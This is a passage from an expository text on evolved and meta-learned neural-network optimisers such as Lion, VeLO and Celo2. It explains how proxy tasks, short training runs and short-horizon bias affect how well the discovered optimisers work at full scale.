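The search avoided fully testing equivalent programs more than once by comparing their behaviour. It ran each new program for ten training steps and ten validation steps, then turned the rounded predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matched an earlier program's, the new program received the earlier program's score. This made the search four times faster, and hurdles made it another five times faster. Ten steps may not be enough to distinguish programs that differ only in the long run, for instance because one shrinks its step size very slowly, so a program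 could receive another's score without a full test.

Real and colleagues ran 20 searches and took one winner from each. On the held-out pairs, 13 of the 20 winners beat a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. The other seven did not, even though the held-out tasks matched the search tasks in type and size.

Real and colleagues retuned all the constants in the best of the 20, then tested it on full-size CIFAR-10 images. They gave the hand-designed baselines as much tuning compute as they had spent on finding and tuning the evolved algorithm. The evolved algorithm reached 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. It also beat the two-layer network by 0.4 to 3 points on pairs of classes from three other datasets. These baselines were weak by the standards of the time, because the search space couldn't express convolutions.

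Retuning the constants was not always enough. An evolved program might set its step size to the product of some vector with itself because that product happened to have a suitable value on the search tasks. On a new task, the product changes and the step size is wrong, but the program has no step-size constant to retune. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace each with a constant.

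They also tested how changes to the proxy affect the algorithms that evolve. Starting from a working neural network, they ran 30 searches with each modified task and 30 with a control:

| Change to the task | What evolved | Modified task | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise added inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A step size that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
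| Ten classes instead of two | A step size calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Noise and shrinking step sizes are familiar techniques for training with little data or little time. Nobody knows why the third adaptation helps, but it appears too often to be due to chance. Some searches kept the original task, so the difference in outcomes must come from the change to the proxy.

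The shrinking step size also illustrates the risk of short runs. One evolved program starts with a step size of 0.37 and replaces it with its arctangent after each example. By calculation, the step size falls to about 0.014 after 8,000 examples, the length of the short run. In a run ten times as long, the last nine-tenths of training would use even smaller steps. The formula depends only on the number of examples processed, so it can't adjust to a longer run.

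### The proxy tasks behind Lion

Chen and colleagues used two proxy tasks for the 20-minute tests in their search:

| | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer, 3 layers, 96 units wide | Transformer, 2 layers, 128 units wide |
| Data | 10% of ImageNet, at 64 × 64 pixels | LM1B, a billion-word text collection |
| Training steps | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Examples per step | 64 | 64 |
| Fitness | Validation accuracy | Validation perplexity |

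Both networks have at most about a million weights. The language proxy trains on about 41 million tokens (pieces of text). The largest language model Chen and colleagues later trained from scratch had 7.5 billion weights and used 300 billion tokens.

The difference in the number of steps is much smaller. That language model took about 100,000 steps, five times as many as its proxy, and the vision transformers trained on ImageNet took about 94,000, three times as many as theirs. Chen and colleagues saved computation mainly by using tiny networks and small batches, so a rule that works only for the first few hundred steps would have had little advantage in their search.

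Good programs were too rare in the search space for random sampling to find. On a proxy task that needed little compute, the best of more than two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that could change only AdamW's constants, even though that search had four times the compute. The improvement therefore involved more than better constants, at least on the proxy.

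Chen and colleagues detected duplicate programs by comparing their code. Before running a program, the search assigned a number to each input and function, then combined these into a single number that identified the whole calculation. Towards the end of a search, about 90% of new programs matched an earlier one, so the check cut computation roughly tenfold. Unlike a comparison of behaviour over ten steps, it doesn't treat two programs as duplicates when their behaviour differs only late in training.

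Fitness varied a lot between repeated searches, so the researchers ran five from the same starting point. They then ran further searches from the best program found so far, which raised fitness again. Together, the searches took about 3,000 chip-days.

### Meta-overfitting in 50 searches

Chen and colleagues plot two searches. Meta-overfitting began about 15% of the way through one and about 90% of the way through the other. The search that overfitted later also reached the better result on the larger meta-validation task.

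Of 50 searches, half began to meta-overfit early, while a long tail began much later. Searches that meta-overfit later reached better peak meta-validation performance on average, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they tend to find programs that generalise better.

Part of this relationship is expected, because a search that keeps improving on the larger task until 90% of the run has had six times as long to improve as one that stops at 15%. Noise also makes the turning point hard to locate, since the highest point of a flat, noisy curve can fall anywhere. Still, the 50 searches show that the right moment to stop varies too much for any fixed length to suit them all.

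Frequent checks on the larger task would take a lot of compute. If a task 500 times larger takes 500 times as much compute, testing one program on it occupies a chip for about a week. A whole search uses 300 chip-days, so just over 40 such tests would use as much compute as the search.

### Selection on larger tasks

The fittest program may not be the best one, so Chen and colleagues collected promising programs from the searches and tested them on a series of larger tasks, which they call funnel selection. In their example, task B is ten times the size of the proxy, with a larger model and more steps. Only programs that beat the baseline optimiser on B go on to task C, which is 100 times the size of the proxy.

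The funnel uses little compute compared with the search. Suppose 100 programs enter the funnel and ten pass the first stage. If compute grows in proportion to the size of the task, B takes 200 minutes per program and C about 33 hours. The two stages together then need about 670 chip-hours, less than a tenth of the 7,200 a single search uses.

Funnel selection resembles the hurdles in So and colleagues' search, but it increases model size as well as training length. A program that works only on tiny networks can pass any number of hurdles on the proxy and still fail on B. The funnel can't recover a program with poor fitness on the proxy, because such a program never enters it. The largest target jobs were more than 10,000 times the size of the proxy, so a program that passed C still had to work at a scale at least 100 times larger than C's.

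### From the evolved program to Lion

The raw program that led to Lion has 21 statements, many of which have no effect on the result. Automatic removal of these leaves 12. In the notation used for Lion earlier, they amount to this:

```
g = arcsin(clip(g))
c = 0.1·g + 0.9·v
v = 1.109·c − 0.109·g
w = w − η·(c/√(c²) + 0.46·w)
```

Here v is the only quantity that affects later steps, and clip limits the overall size of the slopes. Chen and colleagues simplified the rest by hand. The expression c/√(c²) is c divided by its own size, which is its sign. They removed clip and arcsin after observing no loss of quality without them. They could also remove a line that calculated a hyperbolic cosine, because the program overwrote its result at the next step.

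They also merged the two lines that update c and v. Substituting the first into the second gives

```
v = 1.109·(0.1·g + 0.9·v) − 0.109·g = 0.998·v + 0.002·g
```

Chen and colleagues describe the pair as equivalent to a single average with a factor of about 0.99, which comes from rounding the constants to 0.9 and 1.1. The unrounded constants give 0.998. An average with a factor of 0.99 draws mainly on about the last 100 steps, and one with a factor of 0.998 on more than 500, so Lion's memory is much shorter than the evolved program's.

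For language models, Chen and colleagues shortened it further by setting the factor to 0.98, and they tuned the step size and weight decay separately for each task. The form of the rule carried over from the proxy to the large tasks, but people chose most of the constants. They also tuned the baseline optimisers, which made the comparison fairer.

### Which step produced the result

Lion came from an evolutionary search, selection through a funnel of larger tasks, and simplification by hand. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much each step contributed. To do that, they would have had to train large models with the fittest programs from the search and with the unsimplified programs that passed the funnel. They also don't report how many programs entered or passed each stage of the funnel.

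The turning points in the 50 searches are indirect evidence that testing on larger tasks probably helped, because they show that the fittest program on the proxy is often not the best on a larger task. The only support for simplification is the remark that removing clip and arcsin did no harm. Chen and colleagues describe the idea that simpler programs generalise better as their intuition. Simplification did save memory, because Lion keeps one running average for each weight while AdamW keeps two.

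"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" reports that replacing Lion's two averaging rates with a single one lowered ViT-S/16's ImageNet accuracy from 79.46% to 78.23% or 78.19%, depending on the rate. AdamW reached 78.89%, so taking the sign of a running average is not enough to beat it. The 2017 search could not have found Lion's combination, because the formulas it searched used running averages with fixed rates.

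Chen and colleagues say they chose Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its results, so performance on the proxy was not the only criterion. Because they report large-scale results for only one winner, their paper doesn't show how often the whole procedure would produce an optimiser that works at full scale.

### Where Lion did no better

Lion's gains were largest on vision tasks. The baseline in this table is AdamW, except for the 7.5-billion-weight language model, where it is Adafactor, another hand-designed optimiser:

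| Setting | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same with strong augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Masked language model, 731 million weights, perplexity | 3.25 | 3.18 |
| Language model, 7.5 billion weights, perplexity | No difference | No difference |

Lion's lead on ViT-B/16 fell from about two points to 0.65 with strong augmentation, which randomly alters the training images so that the network can't simply memorise them.

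On the largest language dataset, with 1.6 trillion tokens, Lion and Adafactor had the same perplexity throughout training for models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights. Models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on a set of language tasks, but this advantage shrank as the models grew, from 1.0 point for the smallest model to 0.6 for the largest on tasks that require generating text. Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. Lion also did not clearly improve the base model of Imagen, which generates images from text.

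Chen and colleagues point out that the language and text-to-image tasks on which Lion gained little have massive, high-quality datasets. This may be connected to the proxy. The proxy's vision task made 15 passes over only about 128,000 images, so it favoured optimisers that regularise, or keep a network from memorising its training data. Lion seems to do this, since a ViT-B/16 trained with it fits its training images less closely than one trained with AdamW but is more accurate on new ones. Regularisation helps less when the dataset is so large that the network rarely sees the same example twice.

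Chen and colleagues also report that the search was more likely to find optimisers with better regularisation when they reduced the amount of data in the proxy, which fits this explanation. In one of these optimisers, the strength of the weight decay depends on the product of weights and slopes, so the rule shrinks the weights when larger weights would increase the loss. They give no counts, so this is weaker evidence for the explanation than the 30 paired searches with 80 and 800 examples in *AutoML-Zero*. They did not test whether a proxy with more data would have produced an optimiser that does better on the largest datasets.

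Lion benefited from a difference in batch size between proxy and target. The proxy used batches of 64 examples, and Chen and colleagues think Lion is probably no better than AdamW with batches smaller than that. Lion's advantage grows with the much bigger batches used in large training runs. On ViT-B/16, AdamW worked best with batches of 256 and Lion with batches of 4,096. With 32,000 examples per batch, Lion led by 2.5 points. The search had not selected for this advantage, because the batch size on the proxy never changed. All these comparisons come from Lion's designers.

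### Early stopping in two stages

Morgan and Hougen had a single graphics processor for the search in *Neural Optimizer Equation, Decay Function, and Learning Rate Schedule Joint Evolution* (2024), so they put more effort into dropping poor candidates early. Each candidate combined an update formula with optional decay functions, which change the strength of parts of the formula during training.

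Every new candidate first had to minimise a simple sum of squares, a problem that takes almost no computation. If it failed at every step size, the search rejected it before training any network. The candidates that passed went through two further stages on a small convolutional network with CIFAR-10:

- The search trained the network for 800 steps at each of seven step sizes. It rejected the candidate if none of these runs reached a training accuracy of 25%, where guessing gives 10%.
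- It then trained the network for up to 8,000 steps with the best step size. If training accuracy was below 40% at any point after the first 1,000 steps, it stopped and used the best validation accuracy so far as the candidate's fitness.

These thresholds are low and don't rise as the population improves, so they work like the easy tasks that other searches use as gates. They save only a moderate amount of computation, because a candidate that fails the 25% test still uses about 40% of the steps in a full evaluation (5,600 of 13,600) to try seven step sizes. Choosing the step size after only 800 steps may also favour values that do well early in training.

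Morgan and Hougen found that the usual tournament search settled on one solution too quickly. They instead followed 50 separate lines of descent. In each line, the best of several mutated copies replaced its parent. An optimiser that starts slowly competes only with its siblings, so a fast starter in another line can't displace it.

In earlier work on loss functions, the two had found a poor match between small proxies and large models. They therefore tested the best optimisers from each run on larger and larger networks:

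| Stage | Optimisers per run | Weights in the network | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | About 1,800 | 0.21 million | Up to 8,000 |
| First elimination round | 50 | 0.38 million | 16,000 |
| Second | 24 | 0.84 million | 16,000 |
| Third | 12 | 1.49 million | 16,000 |
| Final test | 6 | 20.3 million | 64,000 |

In the elimination rounds, the researchers trained each network three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of a lucky run. They then chose six optimisers by hand, restarted evolution from them and reported ten final designs, named Opt1 to Opt10.

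Several of these beat Adam when training image classifiers from scratch but did worse on other tasks. For Opt10, Morgan and Hougen also tested the rule without its decay function:

| Optimiser | CIFAR-100, from scratch | Photographs of cars, fine-tuning | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 77.24% | 91.30% | 68.56 |
| Nesterov momentum | 77.78% | 91.29% | 65.33 |
| Opt10 | 79.80% | 89.20% | 71.99 |
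| Opt10 without its decay function | 78.12% | 90.58% | 65.34 |

Fine-tuning means further training a network that has already been trained on another dataset. The decay function added 1.7 points on CIFAR-100, but it lowered the score on the car photographs by 1.4 points and raised perplexity on text from 65.3 to 72.0. Much like feature b in the two-feature model, it improves results on tasks similar to the proxy and worsens them elsewhere. Morgan and Hougen suggest that the decay function may be specific to image recognition. But Opt9 did worse on text without its decay function, so the pattern doesn't hold for every design.

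The elimination rounds could not have revealed this problem because, although they used larger networks and longer runs, they only tested training image classifiers from scratch. Testing at a larger scale removes candidates that depend on small networks or short runs, but it can miss those that depend on the type of task.

### A search with 500-step runs

In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) evolved weighted sums of up to four standard terms, along with settings such as the step size and its schedule. Each candidate trained small convolutional networks for 500 steps on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The search ran 50 generations of 50 candidates in about 13 hours on one graphics processor.

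The winning optimiser adds the sign of the gradient to Adam's step. Its score is test accuracy plus a small bonus for low training loss. After 1,000 training steps, it scored 0.697 on CIFAR-10, against 0.647 for Adam, and averaged 0.895 over the three datasets, against Adam's 0.872.

This is weak evidence of a better optimiser. The search had used test accuracy in its fitness score, so the test images were no longer independent. The final comparison kept the same networks and datasets and only doubled the number of steps. The step size may also explain part of the gain. Marfinetz describes it as slightly higher than Adam's usual 0.001, but the rule multiplies its Adam term by 3.63, which makes that term's effective step size about 0.0044. The winner also raises its step size gradually at the start and lowers it later. Marfinetz doesn't report tuning Adam's step size or giving Adam the same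 schedule.

The evolved settings show signs of being tuned to short runs. Adam normally averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, twice the length of an evaluation in this search, while the winning optimiser averages them over about 16. Marfinetz notes that such short averaging windows may suit 500-step runs and need testing in longer ones. Marfinetz also lists as limits that the result comes from a single search and leaves out Lion.

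These searches differ greatly in how long they trained each candidate and how far they tested the winners before choosing among them:

| Search | Final scoring run for each candidate | Largest task used to choose among winners |
|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | At most about 2,250 steps | Wide ResNet, 300 epochs |
| Real and colleagues | 8,000 examples, one per step | New tasks of the same size |
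| Chen and colleagues | 20,000 or 30,000 steps | 100 times the size of the proxy |
| Morgan and Hougen | Up to 8,000 steps | Network with 20.3 million weights, 64,000 steps |
| Marfinetz | 500 steps | None |

The search that found Lion used the longest runs on the proxy and selected candidates on much larger tasks, and Lion has the strongest results at scale. But that search also had far more compute than the two most recent searches in the table and a less restricted set of possible programs, so five searches aren't enough to tell which difference mattered.

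*CliffSearch* (2026) describes a search in which AI agents develop theory and code together. In one experiment, the starting population included Adam, AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser. After the search had scored 32 entries, including the starting ones, the original Adam still had the best score, 2.44 (lower is better). A new variant of Muon scored 2.87, compared with 3.92 for the original Muon. AdamW scored 4.82, almost twice Adam's score, although the two differ only in how they apply weight decay. Such a large gap suggests that settings such as the step size affected the scores at least as much as the update rules did.

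## Optimisers trained as neural networks on small tasks and short runs

When the optimiser is a small neural network, meta-training adjusts its weights, usually called meta-parameters. It drops no candidates early, but it still uses short training runs on small networks as a proxy, because longer runs on larger networks would take too much compute.

### Meta-training

In each inner run, the learned optimiser trains a network. The outer loop then turns the training losses into one score, the meta-loss, and shifts the meta-parameters in the direction that lowers it.

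To find that direction, evolution strategies draw a small random change ε, run the inner loop once with ε added to the meta-parameters φ and once with ε subtracted, and compare the two meta-losses L:

```
estimated slope = ε · (L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)) / (2σ²)
```

σ is the standard deviation of ε. Suppose φ is a single number, σ and ε are both 0.01, and the meta-loss is 1.20 at φ + ε and 1.24 at φ − ε. The estimated slope is −2, so the outer loop raises φ. With many meta-parameters, it averages estimates from many such pairs.

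Backpropagation, the usual way to compute slopes in a neural network, works badly through a long inner loop. A tiny change in the meta-parameters can send the training run down a different path, so the slopes become enormous or change abruptly. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) point out in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* that averaging over random changes smooths out these jumps. Averaging doesn't reduce the computation each long run takes, though, and the outer loop needs thousands of updates.

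The meta-loss can be the average training loss over the run or the loss at the end. The average counts early losses as much as late ones, so it adds a bias towards optimisers that reduce the loss quickly at first, even when the run is long.

### Why short runs favour small steps

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed that tuning on short runs leads to learning rates that are too small for long runs. They analysed this *short-horizon bias* on a simple valley-shaped loss with noisy gradients.

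A case with two directions is enough to show the effect. The numbers here are invented, but the model is theirs. Let the curvature h be 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the shallow one. At each step, the optimiser sees the slope of a valley whose lowest point has moved by a random amount c, with mean zero and variance 2 in each direction. This stands for the noise that comes from training on small batches. If θ is the distance from the true lowest point and α the learning rate, one step of gradient descent gives

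```
new θ = θ − αh(θ − c) = (1 − αh)·θ + αh·c
```

Let A be the average of θ². Because c is independent of θ and averages zero, squaring both sides and averaging gives

```
new A = (1 − αh)²·A + 2(αh)²
loss  = ½ · (A_steep + 0.01 · A_shallow)
```

The loss leaves out a constant that no optimiser can remove. In the formula for A, the first term is progress towards the lowest point and the second is noise.

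In the steep direction, a learning rate of 1 cancels the old distance in one step, but the noise then keeps the loss at 1.0. A rate of 0.1 settles more slowly, but at a loss of 0.05. In the shallow direction, noise hardly matters, and the larger rate is much better because it shrinks the distance by 1% per step instead of 0.1%.

Suppose training starts at a distance of 2 in the steep direction and 20 in the shallow one, so that each contributes 2 to the loss. The formulas then give these losses:

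| Learning rate | After 10 steps | After 200 steps | After 200 steps, the last 20 at a rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 2.05 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 2.64 | 1.04 | 0.12 |

A search that scored these four rates after 10 steps would choose 0.2 and rank 1.0 last. But if the learning rate drops at the end of the long run, starting at 1.0 gives about one-eighth the loss of starting at 0.2. The 20 steps at the low rate quickly remove the noise in the steep direction, but they are far too few to make up for the slow progress that a rate of 0.2 makes in the shallow direction. The learning curves cross, as they do for slow starters in successive halving. Repeating the 10-step run would not reduce the error, because it is a bias.

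The bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. Wu and colleagues compare a greedy schedule, which picks whatever lowers the loss most at the next step, with one optimised for the end of the run. Without noise, the greedy choice of learning rate and momentum is also the best in the long run. With noise, the greedy choice is still the best for plain gradient descent if all directions have the same curvature and noise.

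They then combined noise with very uneven curvature in a problem with 1,000 directions, run for 250 steps. The greedy schedule ended with a loss of 63.86 and the best fixed settings with 42.19, while the schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.25. That schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell.

### Short-horizon bias in real networks

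Wu and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits with a learning rate that fell over time. They chose its starting value and speed of decay to minimise the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, then tested the resulting schedules in runs of 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen for 100 steps ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule chosen for 20,000. The differences in classification error were smaller, but even the schedule chosen for 1,000 steps had a noticeably higher test error than those chosen for longer runs.

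In another experiment, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate during training using a five-step look-ahead. The rate soon became very small, whatever its starting value, and progress slowed. Wu and colleagues tried to remove the noise by using the same batch for all five steps, but the chosen rates were then so large that training became unstable.

Improving the outer loop can produce an optimiser that does worse in long runs. In early trials, some searches got stuck at settings that scored poorly in short runs but happened to work well in long ones. A search that minimised the short-run score more thoroughly would have moved away from them. Meta-overfitting in the search for Lion looked similar.

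These experiments tuned only the learning rate and momentum, but Wu and colleagues expect the same problem in learned optimisers, which can reduce their step sizes without an explicit learning rate. Adagrad, a hand-designed optimiser, does this by dividing each step by a quantity that grows throughout training.

### Longer and gradually lengthened runs

The most direct remedy is longer inner runs. But a run ten times as long takes ten times the compute, and it still yields only one update if the outer loop updates the optimiser only at the end of each run. Long runs also help little early in meta-training, when the optimiser is so poor that training usually diverges before the end.

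One can therefore start with short runs and lengthen them as the optimiser improves. This avoids wasting compute on runs that diverge, and the later updates reflect the optimiser's behaviour over longer periods. Lengthening the runs does not help with target runs longer than the longest run in meta-training.

Another common method draws a random length for each run, with short lengths more likely. Training for the 2026 optimiser Celo2, for example, used lengths drawn between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, which makes half the runs shorter than about 450 steps. Since every run begins at step 1, early steps are trained far more often than later ones. By calculation, the first 100 steps take up about 16% of all inner training, roughly as much as all steps after step 1,000. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue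 that this wastes compute on behaviour the optimiser has already learned and leaves later steps under-trained.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Dividing a long run into short segments and updating the meta-parameters after each one gives more updates, but with ordinary evolution strategies it also brings the bias back. Each segment gets a new random change to the meta-parameters, which is scored only by the loss in that segment, so its effects on later segments are not counted.

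Vicol and colleagues correct this with persistent evolution strategies. They run many copies of the inner training side by side. Each copy keeps its own network from one segment to the next, along with the sum of all the random changes it has received so far. The method multiplies the loss in each segment by that sum instead of by the latest change alone:

```
ordinary:    ε₂ · L₂ / σ²
persistent:  (ε₁ + ε₂) · L₂ / σ²
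```

These are the terms for the second segment, averaged over the copies. Suppose the only meta-parameter is a step size and the run has two segments. Raising the step size by one unit in the first segment adds 1 to the loss there but lowers the loss in the second segment by 3, because the network starts that segment from a better position. Raising it by one unit in the second segment adds 1 to the loss there. Raising it by one unit throughout the run therefore changes the total loss by 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which is an improvement.

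The ordinary method counts only the 1 in each segment, so it estimates a slope of +2 and lowers the step size. The persistent method gets +1 in the first segment and −3 + 1 = −2 in the second, because the first change is still part of the sum. The total is −1, which is correct.

Vicol and colleagues tested both methods by meta-training an optimiser on a small CIFAR-10 network, with runs of 1,000 steps divided into segments of four steps. Persistent evolution strategies reached lower losses and gave more consistent results from different starting values. Vicol and colleagues also tuned a learning-rate schedule for 5,000 steps of training on handwritten digits. With segments of 10 or 100 steps, the ordinary method settled on poor schedules, while the persistent method found the region containing good ones.

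The method has some drawbacks. Each copy has to store its network and its sum of changes. The estimates can become noisier with more segments, because the sum then contains more random changes. The meta-parameters also change during a run, so the network at a late step is partly the product of older versions of the optimiser. Vicol and colleagues suggest small updates to limit this effect.

Persistent evolution strategies remove the bias that comes from cutting a run into segments, but they don't lengthen the run. An optimiser trained on 1,000-step runs still gets no training signal from step 50,000.

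### VeLO: meta-training on a very large scale

The small networks used in meta-training are also a proxy. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) describes earlier optimisers that failed when researchers changed only the network's activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) from logistic to ReLU. The 2020 learned optimiser, with around 6,000 training tasks, was one attempt to solve this problem by varying the tasks.

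*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used about 1,000 times as many tasks and 100 times as much compute. Meta-training took around 4,000 TPU-months, spread over thousands of chips for four weeks. A program generated the tasks by combining a type of network, a dataset, a loss function and settings such as width and depth. It altered some tasks further, for example by lowering the numerical precision. To save compute, it chose fast tasks more often than slow ones.

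To train VeLO, Metz and colleagues ran every inner loop to the end and used the final training loss as the meta-loss, because this produced lower final losses than using the average loss over the run. During meta-training they increased the size of the tasks and the length of the runs, first up to 20,000 steps and then up to 200,000 in a final phase. VeLO also receives the planned number of steps as an input. It learned to lower its step sizes near the end of training, when the loss drops sharply.

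"VeLO: Training Versatile Learned Optimizers by Scaling Up" first tests VeLO on 83 fairly small tasks, similar to those in meta-training. It measures speed by how long Adam, with a tuned learning rate, takes to reach the loss that VeLO reaches after 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on all 83 tasks, more than four times as fast on about half and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam.

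VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam settings on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs machine-learning benchmarks. It did worse on the sixth, which was to train a network that predicts properties of molecules.

VeLO did worse the further a task was from its training. It fell behind hand-designed optimisers on models with more than about 500 million weights, and few of its training tasks had used models even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than Adafactor with default settings. On one scientific task, it did far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but it did worse than the baseline in runs of 200,000 steps or more, and its own results got worse with longer training. Training on a much larger proxy therefore raised the limits on model size and run length but did not remove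 them.

VeLO also performed poorly when training continued beyond the planned number of steps. Every meta-training run had started from random weights, so VeLO had never been meta-trained to start from an already trained network.

### An independent test of VeLO

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers on four MLCommons tasks. They tried to choose tasks close to VeLO's meta-training and used one fixed group of settings for each hand-designed optimiser, without tuning. For each task, they set a target by taking the best typical result of any optimiser after 75% of the time allowed, and measured how long each optimiser needed to reach it. In the resulting score, 1 means fastest on every task and 0 means never reaching the target in time or being far slower than the fastest:

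| Optimiser | Score for training targets | Score for validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, planned for 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The two optimisers not shown, both forms of gradient descent with momentum, scored 0 on both.

Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO trains no faster than its competitors, which is true for the training loss it was meta-trained to minimise. Adam reached the training target first on all four tasks, while VeLO reached it on only one. However, VeLO had the best validation scores when they measured time. Rezk and colleagues suggest that overfitting hurts performance on several of the tasks, so that an optimiser which fits the training data less closely does better on new data. On ImageNet, for a fixed number of steps, VeLO's training loss was more than twice Adam's,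 but its validation accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 69.8% for Adam. A baseline with tuned settings reached 77.4%.

They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the planned number of steps affects the outcome. When the planned steps covered the full time, VeLO reached the training target on the molecular task but not on the ad-click prediction task. When they covered 75% of the time, the two results were reversed.

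Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. VeLO makes much of its progress near the end of a run, so a target based on the 75% mark puts it at a disadvantage when it is configured for the full time. But this can't explain the whole gap in training speed, since the version configured for 75% scored no better. The baselines matter too. Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with tuned Adam on six tasks and found that its weakest result was on the molecular one. Rezk and colleagues did not tune Adam, and in their test the molecular task was the only one on which VeLO reached the lowest training loss.

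### Small tasks again: Celo and Celo2

If the benefit of VeLO's scale was limited, a better design might achieve as much with less compute. *Celo* (2025) describes an optimiser meta-trained on a small, fixed set of tasks in 24 GPU-hours. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes its successor, which took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or nearly three million chip-hours, though on different chips.

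Celo2 is trained on four image classification tasks, all of which use very small networks and pictures reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. The inner runs last at most 2,000 steps, and persistent evolution strategies update the optimiser every 50 steps. The meta-loss is the average over the run, the measure that Metz and colleagues had rejected.

The main change is that Celo2 doesn't set its own step size. A small network computes an update for each weight, and the program then rescales the updates for each group of weights to a standard size. The user, who can observe the long run, chooses the learning rate and its schedule on the target task, as with AdamW. Moudgil and colleagues say that Celo failed on large tasks because it also learned the schedule. This fits the analysis of short-horizon bias, in which the bias mainly distorts the size of the steps and how fast they shrink.

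Celo2 also uses orthogonalisation, a technique from Muon that makes an update to a weight matrix act about equally strongly in all directions. Wu and colleagues had suggested that evening out the curvature might make tuning on short runs work. Orthogonalisation may have a similar effect, but Moudgil and colleagues did not test that explanation.

They did test other parts of the design on a language model with 30 million weights, using a simpler version without orthogonalisation:

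| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 3.812 |
| The optimiser also learns a size for each update | 3.900 |
| No rescaling of the updates | 3.961 |
| No random rescaling of the training tasks | 4.417 |

The last row refers to multiplying the small networks' weights by random factors during meta-training, which makes four tasks look like many with different scales. This made the largest difference, so variety seems to matter even when there are few underlying tasks.

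On larger tasks, Celo2 trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times Celo2's longest inner run, and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. It also trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights stably, reaching a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO. On a model with 124 million weights, it roughly equalled Muon. The standard version ended with a slightly higher loss than Muon, 3.368 against 3.356, while a version that used Muon's update scaling beat Muon by 0.0005.

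Moudgil and colleagues used the 30-million-weight language model to compare designs, so these results don't show that four tiny image tasks were enough to find a good optimiser for language models. The language model served as a larger check on what they had meta-trained, much like the funnel of larger tasks behind Lion. Someone who compared designs only on the 8 × 8 images might have made different choices. Celo2 also relies on a learning rate tuned on the target task, and Moudgil and colleagues usually tried seven values in their comparisons.

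### Restarting from later in the run

Huang and colleagues address the imbalance between early and late steps with a method called ELO. It saves the state of the inner training at the point where the loss was lowest, just before it rose again or stopped improving. The next inner run has an 80% chance of starting from this state, and otherwise starts from new random weights. On average, four continuations follow each new start, so the optimiser is trained on much later steps without repeating the early ones each time.

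Used alone, these restarts made meta-training unstable, because the optimiser had to handle difficult late states while it was still poor. ELO therefore begins by imitating an expert, a hand-designed optimiser such as AdamW or Muon. At each step, it calculates where the expert and the learned optimiser would each move the weights, and takes a weighted average of the two. During meta-training, this average shifts from the expert towards the learned optimiser, and the score gradually depends less on similarity to the expert's updates and more on the training loss. By the end, the optimiser can depart from the expert wherever that lowers the loss.

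Meta-training took less than 7 GPU-hours on the same four small image tasks. Huang and colleagues applied ELO to Celo2 and to an older, simpler learned optimiser, and tested the results on ImageNet in runs of 50,000 steps:

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| Simple learned optimiser | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| The same with gradually lengthened runs and some imitation | 71.91% | 67.65% |
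| The same with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

The simple optimiser improved by 43 points on ViT-B/16, while Celo2, whose design already avoids part of the problem, gained about half a point. Practice at later steps explains only part of the improvement. In a separate test on a language model, imitation alone helped substantially, and adding the restarts gave a further gain that grew towards the end of training.

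On language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, Celo2 with ELO had the lowest loss of all the optimisers, including Muon. But Huang and colleagues chose the experts using results on the smaller model and the 80% restart probability using results on the larger one, so neither is a fully independent test. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, which played no part in these choices, ELO still improved Celo2, but not enough to match Muon.

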